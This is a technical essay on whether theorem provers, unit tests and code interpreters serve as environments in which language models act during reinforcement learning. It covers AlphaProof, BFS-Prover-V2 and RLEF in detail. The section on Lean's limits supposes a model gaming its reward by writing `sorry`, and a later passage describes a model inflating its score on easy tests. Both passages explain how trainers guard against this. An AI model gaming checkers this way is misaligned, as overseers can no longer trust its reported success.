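# Theorem provers and code execution as training environments: do they let a language model act on a world?

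## The claim that mathematical training involves no acting on a world

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train these models in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the training program runs the network on an enormous body of existing text and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token a little better. A later stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a scorer rates the model's outputs and the training program makes highly rated outputs more likely. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check most final answers with very little computation.

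Reinforcement learning developed around programs that play computer games and control robots. These programs act on an environment, which is whatever receives an action and returns a response, a reward or both, and they learn how the environment behaves by acting on it. Mathematical training is usually described as a process in which the model answers, a program scores the answer, and the model never acts on anything. This description matters for safety because a system with no experience of acting seems unlikely to become a capable and dangerous agent.

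### Seeing and doing

The objection starts with pretraining, in which a model predicts text that people have already written, and its outputs don't change that text. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, that next-token prediction gives a model a goal. Sutton disagreed, saying that tokens come at you and "if you predict them, you don't influence them". In his view, a language model can predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen.

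The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) expressed the same complaint mathematically in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. He separated questions of association (what does seeing one thing tell me about another?) from questions of intervention (what happens if I do this?), and argued that no amount of passive data can answer questions of intervention by itself. One of his examples is what would happen if a shop doubled a price.

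An invented example shows how the sales record can mislead. Half of all days are hot, and a beach kiosk charges a high price for ice cream on 90% of hot days but only 10% of cool days. On hot days it sells out with probability 0.8 at the high price and 0.9 at the low price. On cool days the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3. The high price therefore makes the kiosk less likely to sell out. If the owner charged it every day, the kiosk would sell out 50% of the time, compared with 60% if the owner always charged the low price. But someone who reads the record without the weather will find that the kiosk sold out on 74% of its high-price days and only 36% of its low-price days, and may conclude that high prices help.

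Pearl's notation distinguishes the two questions. P(sold out | high price) is the probability of selling out given that one observes a high price, here 0.74. P(sold out | do(high price)) is the probability of selling out if one sets a high price oneself, here 0.50. For an agent's action a, the second expression becomes P(outcome | do(a)).

The example also shows a limit of the objection. If the record includes the weather, and the reader knows that weather drives the price, the reader can get the 0.50 from the record alone by averaging the sell-out rates at the high price on hot and cool days, weighted by how common each sort of day is. Pearl gives this formula himself, but he argues that the knowledge of what drives what has to come from somewhere other than the raw figures. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) disputes his claim that causal questions need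 their own notation and writes them in ordinary probability theory, but the two questions are still different in either notation.

A model that imitates people can mistake its own actions for evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so every opening in the records leads to a prize. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, and picks a box at random. If it treats its choice as though the expert had made it, it predicts the prize with certainty, P(prize | a) = 1. The correct probability is P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2, because a blind choice carries no information about the boxes. Ortega and colleagues concluded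 that a system can learn only from the effects of its actions, not from the actions themselves. For any kind of training, we should therefore look at what the model receives after it acts.

The inference from this to safety is weaker. An agent that is dangerous in its own right has to choose actions for their effects, often in circumstances that no text describes, and a system that has only learned correlations should do this badly. Pearl concluded that such systems "cannot serve as the basis for strong AI". But text is full of people's decisions and their results, and as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) observed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, a report of someone's experiment still records an intervention even if a model reads it passively. A model that learns to predict such text may therefore learn a good deal about how agents act. The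 objection is easier to defend if it claims only that the model lacks its own experience of acting, and reinforcement learning is the obvious place to look for that experience.

### Single-answer training, step by step

The standard way to train a language model on mathematics is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a verifiable reward is a score that a program computes. In its simplest form, single-answer training, the model writes one response, a checker scores it and the episode ends. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) uses a small set-up with a single graphics processor, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion weights, and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems.

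The training program draws a problem and gives it to the model as a prompt. The model writes its response token by token, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens. The program collects five responses to each problem, which differ because the choice of tokens is partly random. In the simplest scoring schemes, such as the one in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025), a response scores 1 if its final boxed answer matches the reference solution and 0 if it does not. The working gets no separate credit.

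The training program then uses the scores to change the model's weights. The algorithm in this set-up is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). *Kernelized Advantage Estimation* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lays out its arithmetic. If two of the five responses are right, the average score is 0.4, so each right response has an "advantage" of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.4. For each response Y to a prompt X, the program computes ∇ log π(Y | X), the direction to shift the weights to make Y more probable. It multiplies that direction by the advantage, averages over all the responses in the batch and moves the weights a small step along the result. This makes right responses more probable and wrong ones less probable. If all five are right, or all five wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the average.

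The program then moves on to whichever problem the dataset supplies next. The run samples about 186,000 responses over 580 updates of 64 problems each, and a right-or-wrong check returns at most one bit of information per response.

For this objection, interventional experience is training data in which the model sees responses that its own actions produced. Single-answer training contains almost none, because the only feedback is a number assigned after the model has finished its answer. The model never sees this number, which affects it only through a change in its weights. If the third line of a solution contains a mistake, the model gets no feedback on it before writing the fourth, and it has no chance to try a step and see the result.

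"Almost" is needed there because the score does depend on what the model wrote. Over many attempts, training favours ways of working that tend to end in right answers, and this is knowledge of the effects of actions, though limited. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, tentatively suggests, however, that many of the gains on mathematics may come less from exploring an environment than from the model settling into effective response formats. If so, the reward mostly selects among habits the model already had from pretraining.

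### Bandits and decision processes

Reinforcement learning has standard terms for how much an action can change, and the dispute over mathematical training is often about which term applies.

A contextual bandit is a decision problem in which each action earns an immediate reward and does not affect later situations. It consists of a distribution D over situations, a set A of actions, and a reward r(x, a) for taking action a in situation x. Gong and colleagues describe verifiable-reward training as a contextual bandit in which the prompt is the situation and the whole response is the action.

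In a Markov decision process (MDP), actions change a state, and the state determines what can happen next. An MDP is written as a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ), where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P is the transition function, which takes the current state and action and gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. R is the reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

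A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. It adds a sixth element to the MDP tuple, giving (S, A, P, R, γ, O), where O determines what the agent observes in each state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) adopted this framework from operations research in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, which became a standard reference for it in AI.

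A trainer can build a task in each of these forms from the fact that the sum of the first n odd numbers is n² (for example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9).

| Form | Situation or state | Action | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandit | The question "What is the sum of the first 100 odd numbers?" | A complete written solution | 1 if the final answer is 10,000, otherwise 0 |
| MDP | The list of statements still to prove, at first only the general formula | One proof step, such as induction on n | A new list of statements, and a reward once the list is empty |
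| POMDP | Everything in a computer's memory | A short program that adds up odd numbers | Only what the program prints, and a reward for the final answer |

In the MDP version, choosing induction replaces one statement with two, the case n = 0 and the step from n to n + 1, and the model then has to prove both. The bandit version ends after one action, so the model never has to work from the result of an earlier choice.

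Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) build their survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, on the contrast between training on single responses and agentic training. They class single-response training, including training in which a rule-based checker scores the response, as a "degenerate" Markov decision process (MDP) that starts from one prompt and ends after one action. In agentic training, the model acts repeatedly in a partially observable MDP.

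Single-answer training is also a many-step MDP if each token counts as an action. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action as the next token, and the reward as 0 or 1, given at the end. The transition function only appends the token, so every state after the prompt has exactly one predecessor, and the possible responses form a tree whose branches never rejoin.

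He and colleagues prove a result that shows how unusual this MDP is. Suppose we know, for each possible next token, the chance that choosing all later tokens at random would lead to a right answer. Always choosing the token with the highest chance is then an optimal policy. This works because the result of appending a token is certain, so any token with a chance above zero can still lead to a right answer, and the policy always chooses such a token if there is one. Valuing moves by random play does not generally identify the best policy. Atari games, for instance, can return to earlier positions, and some involve randomness. Nobody can compute the chances exactly for a real vocabulary, so the practical method estimates them. But the theorem highlights that the effect of an action on the state in this MDP is known before training begins, which leaves nothing about that effect to discover by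 acting.

*Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, similarly says that the state grows as tokens accumulate and that there is no external world that changes in response. Yet a table in the same review lists test suites and proof assistants under the heading "Environment".

### Three borderline settings

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs. A model can send it proof steps, called tactics, one at a time. After each tactic, Lean returns either an error or the new tactic state, which lists the goals still to prove and the hypotheses available for each.

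Unit tests are small programs that run another program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected result. A model that writes code can see which tests failed and fix the code before submitting a final version.

When a language model solves math problems with a code interpreter, it pauses its reasoning to write a short program, which the interpreter runs. The model then continues with the printed result or error message added to its context.

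All of these return something other than a final score, while the model can still use it. Zhang and colleagues would count such exchanges as actions, since their definition covers any output that obtains new information through a tool or changes the state of an environment. Sutton, however, told Patel that mathematics is "more like standard planning", a matter of carrying out the consequences of assumptions, whereas the empirical world has to be learned. Pearl's paper partly supports both views. He treats passive data as a dead end, but he also writes that a child learns the effects of interventions by playing with its surroundings, "usually in a deterministic playground". The question is whether responding to each action is enough to make a proof checker or an interpreter a world, or whether it is too closed and deterministic.

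## How Lean answers a proof step

Whether a model receives Lean's tactic state during training depends on how the trainers connect the two. That choice largely determines whether the model acts on Lean or Lean only grades its finished proofs.

### Goals, tactics and the kernel

A theorem in Lean starts as a goal, which consists of hypotheses (the facts available) and a target (the statement to prove). Lean prints the hypotheses, then the symbol ⊢, then the target. A tactic may add a hypothesis, rewrite the target or split one goal into several, and the proof is complete once no goals remain.

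Behind this display, each tactic is a small program that builds part of a proof term, a single expression that encodes the whole argument. A statement in Lean is a type, meaning a specification of a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain this principle in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof. Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that users have to trust, checks that the finished term has the right type. A badly written tactic can waste time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel would reject the term.

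Yao's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), traces this design to LCF, an early proof assistant from Stanford and Edinburgh. It also puts Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users maintain, at more than two million lines by 2025. Most serious proofs in Lean rely on Mathlib.

### A proof in five steps

Take the theorem that "p and q" implies "q and p", for any two statements p and q. In Lean's notation, ∧ means "and", → means "implies", and Prop is the type of statements. Lean's official textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, works through this proof. Before the first step, the tactic state is:

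```
p q : Prop
⊢ p ∧ q → q ∧ p
```

To prove an implication, one assumes its left side. The tactic `intro h` does this and names the assumption h:

```
p q : Prop
h : p ∧ q
⊢ q ∧ p
```

The tactic `cases h` takes the assumption apart, and the user names the pieces hp and hq:

```
p q : Prop
hp : p
hq : q
⊢ q ∧ p
```

The target is now an "and", so each half needs its own proof. The tactic `constructor` replaces the goal with two goals:

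```
p q : Prop
hp : p
hq : q
⊢ q

p q : Prop
hp : p
hq : q
⊢ p
```

Suppose the model now makes a mistake and writes `exact hp`, which offers hp as a complete proof of the first target. That target is q, but hp proves p. Lean returns a type-mismatch error, which gives the type of hp and the type that the goal requires. Both goals stay open. The model can then write `exact hq`, which closes the first goal and leaves:

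```
p q : Prop
hp : p
hq : q
⊢ p
```

Now `exact hp` succeeds, and Lean reports that no goals remain. The same action failed in one state and worked in the next. An MDP, unlike a bandit, can represent this dependence on state.

Lean can also accept a tactic that makes the goal impossible to prove. The textbook's example is 2 + 3 = 5, which Lean can prove in one step. The tactic `generalize` can replace the 3 with an arbitrary number x, which changes the goal to 2 + x = 5. Lean raises no error, but the new goal can't be proved because it is false for most values of x. A model that checks only for error messages would keep trying to prove it.

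Some tactics do far more than the ones above. Hubert and colleagues prove the same theorem about p and q with just `intro P Q h` and `simp [h]`, where `simp` is an automatic simplifier. It is hard to predict what `simp` will do to a complicated goal, and the textbook warns that readers of tactic proofs have to "predict or guess the results of each instruction". By contrast, when a model appends a token to its own text, the result is always predictable because it is just the old text followed by that token.

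### Three ways to connect a model to Lean

In tactic-by-tactic training, the model reads the tactic state, writes one tactic and receives the new state before writing the next tactic. The worked proof uses this procedure, although most systems also search by trying several tactics from each state.

In whole-proof generation, the model reads only the theorem and writes a complete proof, which Lean checks at the end. This is single-answer training with a proof in place of a number, except that Lean checks every step of the proof and doesn't need a reference solution.

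In repair, the model submits a draft proof, reads Lean's messages and revises. According to the textbook chapter *Using Lean as a Proof Assistant*, the error message for an unfinished proof lists the remaining goals, so the model receives much of the information that a tactic state would have contained. Agentic systems add other tools to this loop, such as a search of Mathlib.

| Set-up | Action | State | What the model receives | Reward |
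|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic by tactic | One tactic | The tactic state | The new tactic state, or notice that the tactic failed | A cost per tactic, or credit for tactics on a successful path |
| Whole proof | A complete proof | The theorem, plus any proof text so far | Nothing while it writes | Usually 1 if Lean accepts the proof, otherwise 0 |
| Repair or agentic use | A draft, an edit or a library search | The current draft and the messages so far | Errors, remaining goals and search results | Typically success on the finished proof, if there is any training |

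The last entry is conditional because many agentic systems involve no training on Lean. Yao describes a recent line of work that gives a general-purpose language model access to Lean without changing its weights. The model responds to Lean while it works on a proof, but the developers of the Lean system have not used those responses to train it.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July 2024, and the full method appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof is still a very detailed example of a model that learns by taking steps in Lean.

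Its core is a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, with 3 billion weights. The network reads the tactic state and outputs a set of tactics to try and a value, which estimates how many steps the proof still needs. These outputs guide a tree search that Hubert and colleagues adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Each node is a tactic state and each branch is a tactic.

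At every state s on its way down the tree, the search picks the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1).

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network assigns to the tactic, and the temperature τ makes the distribution sharper or flatter. N(s, a) is how often the search has already tried the tactic, so the second term favours tactics that have high probability but have rarely been tried. The factor c(s) sets the weight of this exploration. Q(s, a) equals γ^(−V(s, a) − 1), where γ is a discount factor and V(s, a) is minus the estimated number of steps left, so it favours short proofs. If γ were 0.9, Q would be 1 for a tactic with an estimated one step left and 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 for one with four.

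When AlphaProof's search reaches a new state, the network proposes several tactics and Lean runs them. The search drops any that fail. If several tactics lead to the same state, ignoring the names and order of hypotheses, it keeps only one. Tactics with different wording can therefore have the same effect, and AlphaProof detects this by running them.

The reward is −1 for each tactic, so the shortest proof has the highest return. When a state has several subgoals, Hubert and colleagues give it the lowest of the subgoals' returns, which is the return of the longest branch. In the worked proof, the two goals after `constructor` each need one more tactic and have a return of −1. The state with both goals also has a return of −1, and the whole theorem has −4. Adding the subgoals' returns would have made it −5. Using the lowest return encourages even splits. Subgoals that need three and four tactics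 give a return of −4, while subgoals that need one and six give −6, although both pairs need seven tactics in total.

AlphaProof's training began with about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, followed by roughly 300,000 pairs of tactic states and tactics from human proofs in Mathlib. For reinforcement learning, the team needed many more theorems than people had written in Lean, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but they could still be used for training, because a wrong translation is still a definite statement, and the system assigned AlphaProof at random to prove or disprove each one.

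The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU is one of Google's AI chips, and producing the formal statements took about another 100,000. During the run, the training program collected the proofs and disproofs the search found. It trained the network to reproduce their tactics and to predict the returns. Failed attempts did not contribute to these updates, and the network never received an error message, since its only input is the tactic state.

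AlphaProof's training data are still interventional experience, because the network's own tactics produced the states it then read. But the experience is selective, because the network learned which tactics belong to successful proofs, and its training did not require it to predict the state Lean would return.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to learn after the main run. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the target theorem, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results, and the network trains on these together with the target. On 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding pure geometry, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two TPU-minutes of search per problem and 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours. Training on variants raised this to 53.9% with 50 TPU-days per problem and 58.3% with 500.

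At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

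### Saving and restoring proof states

AlphaProof's search depends on being able to return to earlier tactic states. Its Lean environment can save a state, give it a unique identifier and restore it later. The search can therefore run different tactics from exactly the same state and compare their effects. The kiosk owner in the earlier example cannot do this, because nobody can charge both prices on the same hot day. In Lean, a single run is normally enough to determine what a tactic does in a given state, so the search can find the effect of do(a) for any tactic a it tries.

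Restoring states also lets AlphaProof search without ever committing to a tactic. In a board game, AlphaZero searches, commits to a move and then searches again from the new position. AlphaProof instead keeps one tree for the whole attempt and moves between branches until it finds a proof or a disproof, or exhausts its budget. Hubert and colleagues can do this because they regard theorem proving as "a single-player game in a perfectly simulated environment".

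When a goal splits, the environment makes a separate copy of the state for each subgoal and fills the other subgoals in that copy with placeholders, so the search can work on each subgoal independently. The finished proof contains no placeholders, and Lean checks it as a whole.

When an agent reads messages and revises drafts, restoring Lean's state does not restore the agent's record of what it has read and tried. Yao built one search that branches from partial proofs and another that branches from an agent's full context. The search over contexts solved a wider range of moderately difficult problems than a single uninterrupted agent did, and used fewer tokens, but the single agent did better on the hardest problems.

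### Lean as an environment and Lean as a grader

BFS-Prover-V2, a prover from the company ByteDance, shows how a formal definition can make Lean the environment. In *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) treat proving as an MDP with the following parts:

- The state S is the tactic state, with its hypotheses and goals.
- The action A is one tactic.
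- The transition P(S′ | S, A) is whatever Lean does with the tactic. A valid tactic produces a new state, and an invalid one produces an error message.
- The reward is +1 for every pair of state and tactic on a successful proof path, and 0 for every other pair.

Training alternates between search and imitation. In each round, the system runs about 10 million tree searches over some 3 million formal statements, then trains the model on tactics from the proofs it found. The reward thus filters what the model imitates. A second filter removes the tactics that were most and least predictable to the model. When progress stalls, the current prover solves the old problems again, often with shorter proofs, and the team trains a fresh copy of the model on a selection of the results.

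Kim and Yun (2026) also define an MDP with one tactic as the action in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, a paper from June 2026. But their state is the proof text so far, and their transition function is

F(s, a) = s ⊕ a,

where ⊕ means that the tactic a goes on the end of the text s. In their words, "Lean feedback affects r, not F", where r is the reward. The model writes a whole proof, and only then does Lean examine it. This is the same kind of transition that He and colleagues described for tokens, with larger pieces of text.

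Kim and Yun use Lean to score each tactic in a proof as well as the whole proof. If Lean accepts the proof, every tactic scores 1. If it does not, the tactics before the first error score d₁, and the tactic with the error and all those after it score d₂. The training program combines these scores with the result for the whole proof and attaches each tactic's score to that tactic's first token.

Suppose a model writes the worked proof with its last two steps in the wrong order: `intro h`, `cases h`, `constructor`, `exact hp`, `exact hq`. Under Kim and Yun's rule, the first three tactics score d₁ and the last two score d₂. The error affects the model only through a later change in its weights. In BFS-Prover-V2's set-up, Lean would reject `exact hp` while both goals were still open, and the search could try `exact hq` next.

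The two definitions differ, even though the theorem and the tactics normally determine Lean's response. A sufficiently capable model could work out the tactic state from the proof text, but if it got a goal wrong, it would receive no correction before its next tactic. Also, two proofs that arrive at identical goals by different routes are in the same state under Xin and colleagues' definition but in different states under Kim and Yun's. Lean is the same program in both cases, but it is part of the world in which BFS-Prover-V2 acts, whereas for Kim and Yun's model it is an unusually detailed grader.

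The more detailed grading somewhat improved an existing prover, STP-Lean, on miniF2F, a collection of mostly high-school competition problems. With 64 attempts per problem, the share it solved rose from 56.7% to 59.2%. On ProofNet, which contains undergraduate mathematics, the share barely changed, from 19.1% to 19.0%.

### Stepwise and whole-proof systems since 2024

Xin and colleagues argue that a prover must see intermediate states to react to them, and that this leads to shorter proofs. Their most striking example is a competition problem about a function f, which BFS-Prover-V2 solves with the single tactic `simp [h₁, h₀]`. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes whole proofs, needed more than 2,000 lines. But a one-tactic proof has no intermediate states to react to, and a whole-proof model could have written the same line. The example may show that stepwise training teaches a model which powerful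 tactics tend to work, but it can't show that the model benefited from feedback during this proof. The comparison also includes only two problems.

The scores from 2025 don't settle the matter either. The percentages below are for miniF2F, as Xin and colleagues report them.

| System (2025) | How it uses Lean | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32 billion weights | Tactic by tactic | 86.1% |
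| The same, with a planner | Tactic by tactic, on subgoals from another model | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Whole proof | 88.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Whole proof | 92.2% |
| The same, with self-correction | Repair | 92.6% |
| Delta Prover | Repair and decomposition into subgoals | 95.9% |
| Seed-Prover | Whole proof, in Xin and colleagues' classification | 99.6% |

The planner in the second row is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which proposes a list of intermediate results. BFS-Prover-V2 tries to prove them in order, and each result it proves becomes a new hypothesis. If the prover gets stuck, the planner is given the results proved so far and revises the plan. The planner acts on Lean indirectly, through the prover, and adds nine percentage points to the system's score.

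These systems used very different amounts of computation, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the methods. The classification is also loose. Xin and colleagues list Delta Prover and the self-correcting Goedel-Prover among whole-proof systems, although Yao describes Delta Prover as an agent that repeatedly repairs its proofs. On ProofNet, where fewer systems have a score, BFS-Prover-V2 solved 41.4% and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 37.1%. AlphaProof also reached 99.6% on miniF2F, but it used up to 500 TPU-days per problem and a version of the benchmark that DeepMind had corrected.

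By 2026, repair with general-purpose models had become a serious alternative to specialized provers. Numina-Lean-Agent gives Lean tools to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Ax-Prover connects language models to Lean through a similar interface. Yao gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 access to Lean and a search of Mathlib, and allowed it 50 calls to the model per problem, but did not train the model on Lean. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 tasks by reading Lean's responses and trying again. Each task asked for a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. These tasks differ from competition mathematics, so the figure isn't comparable with those in the table.

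### Limits, versions and unfinished proofs

Xin and colleagues describe Lean's transitions as deterministic, and in principle the same tactic in the same state does give the same result. But a training system has finite computing resources and may limit how long Lean runs. Kim and Yun stop Lean after 15 seconds. AlphaProof's environment limits the running time of each tactic, in addition to Lean's own limit on the number of computational steps. A step limit gives the same result on any machine, but under a time limit a slow tactic could succeed on an idle computer and fail on a busy one, with nothing in the tactic state to explain the difference to the model.

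Hubert and colleagues also made Lean check its resource use more often and put a hard cap on the size of numbers, to stop runaway calculations early. They compiled some common tactics into faster code, which made several of them six times as fast. Such changes affect which steps finish within the limits but don't change the rules of logic.

The software also changes over time. Xin and colleagues ran all their experiments in Lean 4.10.0. Hubert and colleagues added about 100 elementary theorems and several tactics to their own environment, and Mathlib has since adopted many of them. A proof that cites one of those theorems fails in an environment that lacks it. Even a tactic that cites nothing by name, such as `simp`, can behave differently after an update because it uses the library's simplification rules.

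The most serious problem for a trainer is that Lean accepts an unfinished proof with only a warning. The word `sorry` closes any goal, true or false. Lean provides it so that people can leave a gap to fill later. If a reward program checked only for errors, a model could get full reward for any theorem by writing `sorry`, and reinforcement learning would make that response more likely. AlphaProof's environment rejects any tactic whose result contains `sorry`. The system also reruns each completed proof through the standard version of Lean and confirms that it relies on no axioms beyond the three that Lean's users commonly accept.

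Even then, the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express what its author meant. Hubert and colleagues found statements in miniF2F that were false as written, and others whose hypotheses contradicted each other. Contradictory hypotheses imply every conclusion, so a prover can solve such a problem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

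## How tests and interpreters answer a program

Lean checks that a proof covers every case of a theorem. Unit tests check a program only on the inputs someone chose, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong. An interpreter runs the code and returns the output without checking whether the program is right. Test results and interpreter output can both give a model something to react to before it commits to a final answer.

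### The unit-test loop

In *RLEF* (short for reinforcement learning from execution feedback), Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama models on problems from programming contests. Each problem has public tests, whose results the model sees while it works, and private tests, which stay hidden and help decide the reward. The loop runs as follows:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a Python program.
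2. The training system runs the program on the public tests.
3. If any test fails, the system adds a message to the conversation. It gives the test input and either the wrong output, an error trace, or notice that the program ran out of time or memory.
4. The model reads the whole conversation and writes a complete new program.
5. Once a program passes the public tests, or the model has used its three attempts, the system runs the latest program on the private tests.
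6. The result sets the reward, and the training program updates the model's weights.

The reward r is 1 if the final program passes every test, public and private, and −1 if it fails any. A response without valid code costs 0.2, because in early experiments models sometimes wrote invalid code in attempts before the last. Another term discourages the model from drifting far from its original version. For a response a to a conversation c, the full reward is

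R = r − β log(π(a | c) / ρ(a | c)),

where π is the model in training, ρ is the original model and β is 0.05. The probabilities here are averages over the tokens of the response. If the model in training gives a response twice the probability that the original gave it, the deduction is 0.05 × ln 2 ≈ 0.035, which is small compared with a reward of 1 or −1.

Trainers also choose how much detail the failure message includes. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024) compared several levels. The simplest message shows only whether the program passed. Fuller messages give the expected and actual outputs, and the fullest include a debugger's record of intermediate values. More detail did not always help, partly because it led the models to write less varied programs.

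### One program in three attempts

In one of Gehring and colleagues' examples, the task is to take two whole numbers, l and r, and find the largest possible remainder a mod b, where r ≥ a ≥ b ≥ l. For l = 8 and r = 26 the answer is 12, which is 26 mod 14. The public test contains four such pairs, with correct outputs 0, 1, 12 and 499999999.

The model's first program prints `r % l`, the remainder of r divided by l, when l is more than `r // 2 + 1`. Otherwise it prints `r // 2`, half of r rounded down, which is right when r is odd but one too high when r is even. The system's reply includes "Expected output '0 1 12 499999999' but got '0 1 13 499999999'" (with line breaks between the numbers), followed by "Give it another try" and a reminder of how to format the code. The message doesn't identify or explain the wrong number, so the model has to compare the two lists to find it.

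The second program divides r by every number from l to r and keeps the largest remainder. This is correct but slow. For the last pair, 1 and 999999999, it needs almost a billion divisions, which Gehring and colleagues estimate would take about two minutes. Their default limit is 10 seconds per test, so this time the message is "Execution took too long."

The third program returns to the first program's idea but calculates the remainder instead of assuming it. It sets b to `r // 2 + 1` and prints `r % b`, or `r % l` if l is larger than b. For l = 8 and r = 26, it prints 26 mod 14 = 12. The program passes the public and private tests.

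The two failure messages gave the model different kinds of information. The problem statement already included the public test and its correct outputs, so the first message added only what the model's own program had printed, which a careful model could have worked out. But the problem statement gave no time limit, so the second message revealed something about the computer running the program that the model could not have deduced from the mathematics.

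### What hidden tests hide

Gehring and colleagues describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which each action is one complete response. The model observes the problem, its earlier programs and the feedback on them, but not the private tests.

If the public test had left out the pair 8 and 26, the first program would have passed and the loop would have moved straight to the private tests. Any private test with a small l and an even r would then have made the reward −1, though the model had seen no sign of a mistake. This can easily happen, since the median problem in the validation and test sets has only one public test.

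This is a limited kind of partial observability. A robot in an unfamiliar building can open a door to find out what is behind it, but no action in this loop reveals a private test before the episode ends. The private tests also don't change in response to the model. Gehring and colleagues acknowledge that if the problem statement fully specifies what the program should do, the model could in principle work out everything the private tests contain.

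Some trainers don't hide any tests. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use one test suite for both feedback and reward. They describe the loop as an ordinary MDP whose state is the problem plus all the programs and feedback so far. Each attempt is a complete program that the suite tests from scratch, so the loop is close to a bandit problem.

A test suite can also give partial credit, but rewarding the fraction of tests passed can train a worse model than an all-or-nothing reward. Wang and colleagues found that many tests are easy and redundant. On 53% of the problems in TACO, a collection of programming tasks, more than 90% of the tests already had pass rates above 80% before the model was trained. A model can raise its score by passing more of these easy tests without getting better at the hard ones. Their method gives more weight to tests that programs rarely pass, and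 less to tests that are about as difficult as many others.

### Mathematics with an interpreter

In the unit-test loop, the program is the model's answer. When a model uses an interpreter to solve a mathematical problem, each program is an intermediate calculation that no test checks.

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) from ByteDance train a model with 32 billion weights to work this way. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples. To make the examples, the team took written solutions to mathematical problems and replaced some of the hand calculations with code and its output. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026), which reproduces the method for comparison, gives the number of examples as 2,000.

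The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model reasons in ordinary text and puts any code between two markers. When it writes the closing marker, the system pauses it and runs the code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the system. The system then adds the output or error message to the text, and the model continues. It can write more programs before giving its final answer. The reward is 1 if that answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, with nothing added for code that runs successfully.

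Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, write this process as

o_k = I(c_k),
s_k = s_{k−1} ⊕ r_k ⊕ c_k ⊕ o_k.

Here r_k is the reasoning in step k, c_k is the code, I is the interpreter and o_k is its output. The system appends each new piece to the text so far, s_k. In single-answer training the model writes every token after the prompt, but here the interpreter produces o_k. Feng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both exclude o_k when they calculate the weight update, so training adjusts only the probabilities of tokens the model wrote.

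On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), ReTool answered 67.0% of the questions correctly after 400 training updates. A version trained without an interpreter reached 40.0% after 1,080 updates. This comparison doesn't separate what the model learned by using the interpreter from the advantage of having one during the examination. A better comparison is with ReTool after the first stage, when it could already use the interpreter but scored only 40.9%. Reinforcement learning therefore added 26 percentage points.

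### An output that changes the plan

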